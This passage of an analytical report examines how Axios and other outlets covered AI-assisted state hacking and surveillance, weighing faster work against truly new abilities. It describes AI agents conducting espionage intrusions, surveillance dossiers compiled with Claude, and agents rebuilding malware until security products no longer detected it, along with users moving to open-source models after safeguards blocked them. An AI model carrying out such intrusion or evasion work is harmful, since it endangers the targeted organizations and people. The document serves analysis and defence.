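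Sabin (2026) focused on surveillance in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. She described a consultant in Mali who had used Claude to build a system that collected data from the country's mobile operators and compiled dossiers on people. A religious affairs intelligence office in China had replaced "many teams of analysts" with one office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. These are clear cases of automation, and Sabin presented them that way. She reported that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thought AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but not fundamentally changing whom governments target.

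Sabin also explained why banning the accounts had a limited effect. Mali's government went on to run its system locally with other models, and Klein said other users had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them.

Two days later Axios ran a second story on the report, *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026), by Sabin's colleague Zachary Basu. It listed five cases, including an Iran-linked operation that compiled information on American naval forces. In another, someone linked to China who spoke no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria in the local dialect and recruit them to inform on armed Uyghur groups. This was a productivity gain rather than a new capability, since a state can hire interpreters.

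Neither Axios story mentioned the case most relevant to state-backed hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that had targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Public reporting links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. In CyberScoop, Otto (2026) put the Russian campaign first in the summary under the headline *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

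The Russian hackers used AI at every stage, from gathering information on targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. They also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. AI agents also checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. People set the targets and refined the automated routines when needed.

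This was also a case of automation. Russian spies have long stolen email, written malware and replaced it after defenders discovered it. AI reduced the time and labor needed to replace the malware. Anthropic argued that this shifts the burden onto defenders, "at least in theory", because a new detection no longer slows the attacker for long.

The evidence is better than it was for the Claude Code campaign. Anthropic named the malware and included a section for indicators of compromise, whose absence researchers had noted the year before. Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July. But Anthropic said these cases were the most notable it had found, not typical misuse.

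The same report argues that AI has closed much of the gap between state-backed hackers and individuals. A politically motivated hacker and several criminals had each sustained campaigns against many victims. Anthropic said such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. AI could give individuals without those skills a new capability, while it lets a Russian intelligence service use fewer staff.

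### Vapor Panda and the week of November 6

Sabin (2026) opened *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* with hacked refrigerators, a $6.3 billion cryptocurrency theft and a spying campaign in 14 countries, "all in the span of a week". Only the spying campaign had a well-documented link to AI.

The refrigerator attacks spoiled food at dozens of European grocery stores and affected French blood banks. A former FBI official told Sabin that Russia was a reasonable first suspect, while others saw possible links to Iran. Sabin wrote that no clear evidence connected the attacks to AI or automation. According to the analysis firm Chainalysis, North Korean hackers carried out the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and probably used automation to move the money and cover their tracks. Ordinary software can do that, so the automation need not have involved AI. Neither case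 can go into one of the three categories until investigators show what part AI played, if any.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on October 29, described a spying campaign by Vapor Panda, a China-linked group that had used Artex with DeepSeek and another company's model. Artex is an open-source system of AI agents for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a network, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Sabin reported that Vapor Panda had used it to target more than 200 organizations in 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included government agencies, telecommunications companies and American organizations.

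Sabin's story gave the number of organizations targeted but not how many were breached. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike had confirmed activity inside the networks of nine of the more than 200 targets. The true number may be higher. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) summarized CrowdStrike's findings of extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a compromised interior ministry in the Middle East.

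Vapor Panda's campaign was automated, like the Claude Code campaign. In *ARTEX at Scale*, Trent (2026) emphasized that a person directed the agents, which shared information and tried another route when blocked. In one intrusion, they processed about 1.4 billion tokens, or very roughly a billion words, for planning alone. Adam Meyers, who oversees CrowdStrike's work on hostile groups, had tried Artex. He told Sabin that it did what a human tester would do, at a scale and speed he didn't think a person could match. He also said it was "not magic" and still needed weaknesses to exploit.

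Sabin also cited Google's late-October report that several other groups had used automated security testing tools in recent attacks, and that one China-linked group had gained deep access to a victim's network in as little as 15 minutes. That speed leaves defenders less time to notice an intruder.

CrowdStrike's evidence also bears on the doubts about Anthropic's report, because it makes it harder to argue that AI agents cannot run long attacks. It doesn't confirm Anthropic's figure for the 2025 campaign. CrowdStrike, which makes neither of the models Vapor Panda used, observed the attacks directly and recovered transcripts of the agents' work from a server the hackers had left exposed. But CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and as of Bot Mutiny's summary on November 3, no government or victim had publicly confirmed its account.

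## Did the coverage separate faster work from new abilities?

The coverage usually did, but often well after the opening. All five Axios stories in the table report some limit on what AI had done for the hackers, but the main caveat appears in the first few sentences of only one. The caveats' positions are based on rough word counts.

| Story | What the company reported | Axios's opening | Main caveat and where it came |
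|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, February 14, 2024 | Five state-backed groups used chatbots as a productivity tool | Officials had warned of faster attacks, and "now that reality is here" | No attacks run by a model itself; two thirds of the way down |
| Axios, May 30, 2024 | Five influence operations used OpenAI's models | OpenAI had "yet to see novel attacks" | In the opening |
| Axios, November 16, 2025 | Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign | The dam was "officially broken" | The 80 to 90% figure; just before halfway |
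| Axios, November 18, 2025 | The same | Hackers had automated "parts" of their campaigns | Researchers' doubts; halfway |
| Sabin, November 6, 2026 | Vapor Panda used AI agents against more than 200 organizations | Hackers were finding "new ways" to attack at speed and scale | No clear AI link to the refrigerator attacks, a third of the way down; "It's not magic," near the end |

The February 2024 opening holds up well. Axios wrote about speed, and speed was what Microsoft and OpenAI had described.

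Sabin's "new ways" is harder to defend. She may have meant new tools such as Artex, but readers could easily think she meant new kinds of attack. A week earlier, Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, had reported that Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike saw nothing new in the attacks except their speed and scale. Meyers said that hackers working at a keyboard had typically entered up to 40 commands an hour over the past 15 years, and that with Artex the rate could exceed 1,500. That is more than 37 times as many commands, but it doesn't mean the hackers stole 37 times as much.

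### "Fully" automated, then "parts"

Within two days in November 2025, Axios went from describing a "fully automated cyberattack" to describing hackers automating "parts" of their campaigns. Neither description fits Anthropic's figures well.

Anthropic estimated that people had contributed 10 to 20% of the effort, and wrote that Claude's invented results were still "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". Axios therefore credited Anthropic with a claim that Anthropic's report ruled out. Axios was using "fully" loosely. Later in the story, it described fully autonomous attacks as ones that AI agents carry out "with minimal human input", and Anthropic also called the human role minimal. But few readers would guess that "fully" leaves room for people who choose the targets and approve the break-ins.

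Axios's word "parts" is true but understates a share that large. Three sentences later, Axios added that Claude had automated "up to 90%" of the workload, which gave only the top of Anthropic's range. "Mostly automated" would have been accurate across the whole range.

The second sentence of the November 16 story was a bigger problem. Axios asked readers to imagine Chinese spies tampering with an American water system "with just a few clicks", then wrote that this future was "no longer hypothetical". Anthropic had reported spying but no sabotage. Neither story included Anthropic's statement that the hackers had mainly combined existing tools. The nearest equivalent was a "Reality check" in the November 16 story, which noted that China had kept access to American infrastructure for years.

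### Where the 54% came from

In her October 2025 Deep Dive, Sabin cited a Microsoft finding that 54% of people clicked the link in AI-automated phishing emails, compared with 12% for "phishing lures that didn't use AI". The study behind the figures did not find that AI writes phishing emails four and a half times as well as people do, although readers could easily take the comparison that way.

Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2025) gave the 12% figure for "standard attempts". An endnote in the same paragraph cites the original experiment, which Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran and reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They randomly assigned 101 people to four groups of about 25 and sent them emails. They had recruited the participants mainly through universities, offering a $5 gift card. The participants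 knew to expect targeted marketing emails but not phishing.

The group with the 12% click rate received a generic spam email, which the researchers had toned down until it got past spam filters. Another group received an email written by human experts, and 54% of them clicked. The AI-written emails also had a click rate of 54%, or 56% when a person checked and sometimes edited them.

Two of the groups received emails written without AI, and Sabin reported the result for only the weaker email. Sabin left out that the AI-written emails got no more clicks than those by skilled writers. That result is more relevant to state-backed hackers, because a spy agency can employ people who write convincing emails.

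The AI tool did save a lot of labor. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, they needed about 34 minutes per target to gather information and write an email. The tool did both for about four cents an email, with no human time. In this report's terms, that is automation of work people could already do.

The percentages are also imprecise because each group had only about 25 people, so 12% is three people and 54% is 13 or 14. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 30% for the generic email and from 35% to 71% for the AI emails. The AI emails almost certainly did better than the generic one, but the true ratio could be well above or below four and a half. The study is also too small to show that AI and the experts were exactly equal. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tool tailored each message, so experts with more time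 might have done better. But the models date from 2024, and newer ones might now beat the experts.

Microsoft's phrase "standard attempts" made the figures easy to misread. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* went further than Sabin by comparing AI phishing with "human ones" in its headline.

### Disagreement in the newsletter

Sabin's newsletter has more room for disagreement than a breaking-news story. Two editions, both archived without a byline, handled disagreement differently. On August 12, 2025, after the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences, Axios (2025) described two rival views of AI hacking. One was that defenders still had the advantage, because criminals lacked money and computing power and the models had clear limits. The other was that criminals were already building tools with open-source models and would improve quickly.

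Axios explained that a company that underestimated the threat might be among the first victims, while one that overestimated it might spend millions of dollars preparing for the wrong thing. It then identified the main disagreement as how much AI tools would improve over the next year. This framing was useful because both camps could accept the same facts about current models.

The newsletter was less careful about what attackers were already doing. It ended with John Watters, chief executive of the security firm iCounter, telling Axios that they were using AI to speed up reconnaissance and invent "brand-new attack vectors" for each company. Faster reconnaissance is a productivity gain and new attack vectors could be a novel capability, but Axios put them in one sentence and gave no example of either.

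The July 14, 2026 edition did better, although it dealt with criminals rather than governments. Axios (2026) reported that the barriers to using AI, namely restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change tactics, were starting to fall. In one case, a lone hacker used well-known techniques to complete in 72 hours an attack that would normally take weeks, a clear productivity gain. In another, which the security firm Sysdig called JadePuffer, a single hacker used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware attack. One agent rewrote a piece of attack code in 31 seconds.

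A Sysdig specialist said someone with no ransomware skills could "potentially" run the same kind of operation. That would be a new ability for the beginner, but Axios gave no example of a beginner who had done it.

Under "Reality check", Axios gave reasons to doubt the JadePuffer case. Aaron Walton of Expel, another security firm, said the AI might have made up the bitcoin address. If it did, the agents had automated an attack that could not collect a ransom. The attacker had also failed to encrypt the data in a way that would let the victim recover it. Walton added that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open-source models, which take more expertise and computing power. This qualified the newsletter's own point about access.

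### How the forecasts turned out

In February 2024, Axios wrote that an AI-enabled cyber war "probably won't be here anytime soon". It gave no date and didn't define cyber war, so no event can prove the forecast right or wrong. But it had just defined an AI-enabled attack as one that a model carries out by itself, and 19 months later Anthropic detected something close to that in the Claude Code campaign. If "soon" meant a year, Axios was right, but the forecast would have misled anyone who relied on it for two years, at least on automation. The campaign was spying rather than war, though by November 2026 Sabin was using "cyber war" in a headline about a week of incidents that involved spying, theft and spoiled food.

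On October 25, 2025, Sabin wrote that hackers were "on the verge of" fully automated attacks. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told her that state-backed hackers would automate everything from finding weaknesses to launching attacks, and that the only question was whether it would take three, six or 12 months.

Anthropic published its report 19 days later. It had detected the campaign in mid-September, more than a month before Sabin's newsletter. Venables was right about the direction, but much of what he predicted had already happened without the public knowing.

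On November 16, Axios wrote that experts had for months put fully autonomous attacks 12 to 18 months away, and that the timeline "just shrank". It did not name the experts or say when the 12 to 18 months began. Counting from that day, the forecast would point to between November 2026 and May 2027. By Axios's loose definition, the Claude Code campaign had arguably already met the forecast. If "fully" means without people, neither that campaign nor Vapor Panda's has met it, because people directed both.

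Watters had made a different prediction in August 2025. He said that by the following year, investigators of targeted attacks would be saying "we've never seen that before". Attacks did speed up, but neither Anthropic's June 2026 count nor Meyers's account of Vapor Panda contains much evidence of the novelty he predicted. The count's categories are broad, though, and could hide a flaw unique to one company.

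Later reporting also weakened one of the arguments for caution. In the same August newsletter, Michael Sikorski of Palo Alto Networks said that attackers would need enough money to pay the cloud bills for a series of AI agents. Meyers told Kapko in October 2026 that a mass campaign like Vapor Panda's cost the hackers "very little".

A forecast with a deadline and a definite event is easier to check. In *Cyber chief* (2026), a press release, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Readers can judge that forecast by November 2028.

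### The same subject in CyberScoop

In early 2026, the trade publication CyberScoop ran *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* with a summary under the headline that said Google's research revealed no "novel or paradigm shifting uses" of AI. The article also quoted John Hultquist of Google on why some spies might not want automation, since speed and scale are of little use to them if the operation becomes easier to detect.

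On December 1, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) covered guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. The summary clearly separated speed from novelty, describing "familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further".

But CyberScoop isn't always more careful than Axios. According to the headline on Kapko's story, Vapor Panda compromised 140 targets. CrowdStrike estimated that the group broke into about 70% of the targets, counting both confirmed break-ins and ones in which it had only moderate confidence. The Hacker News had reported confirmed activity on nine networks. Sabin's word, "targeted", was safer. In September, Otto opened his story on Anthropic's threat report with the company's argument that AI had removed state-backed hackers' advantage in skill, and he stated it as fact.

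### Who supplies the evidence

Every person Axios named as a source in the lead items of the two newsletters worked for a security company. Such companies have a reason to make the threat sound large. When Meyers discussed Vapor Panda with CyberScoop, he advised organizations to get better visibility into their devices and accounts, which is much of what CrowdStrike sells. Anthropic ended its report on the Claude Code campaign by arguing that the abilities the hackers exploited also made Claude "crucial for cyber defense".

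AI executives' warnings have drawn similar criticism. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the attack would work or how it would escape law enforcement. The warning was about AI agents acting on their own rather than state-backed hackers, but a reporter can ask for the same explanation of any threat.

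Still, Sabin could not cover this subject without the companies, because few others have the evidence. Axios tells readers where its sources work, so they can at least see the commercial interest. Competitors also check one another, as Walton did with Sysdig's case, but they have less reason to question whether customers need to buy protection at all.

Meyers's statement that he had seen no new abilities deserves more weight than the same statement from OpenAI, which is judging its own product. Meyers works for a security company, which has more to gain from a frightening new kind of attack.

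The NCSC, which sells neither models nor security software, reached a similar view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). It judged that AI was unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Sabin cited this assessment at the end of her November 6 story. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported that Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, expected the danger to grow "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a far larger scale.

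In December the NCSC used stronger language in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The title refers to what AI can do, not what hackers have done with it.

The NCSC has its own aims, including getting British organizations to spend more on security, and it depends partly on the companies for evidence. In November its officials cited the surge in flaws that software makers were finding and fixing as a sign that AI was transforming hacking, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.
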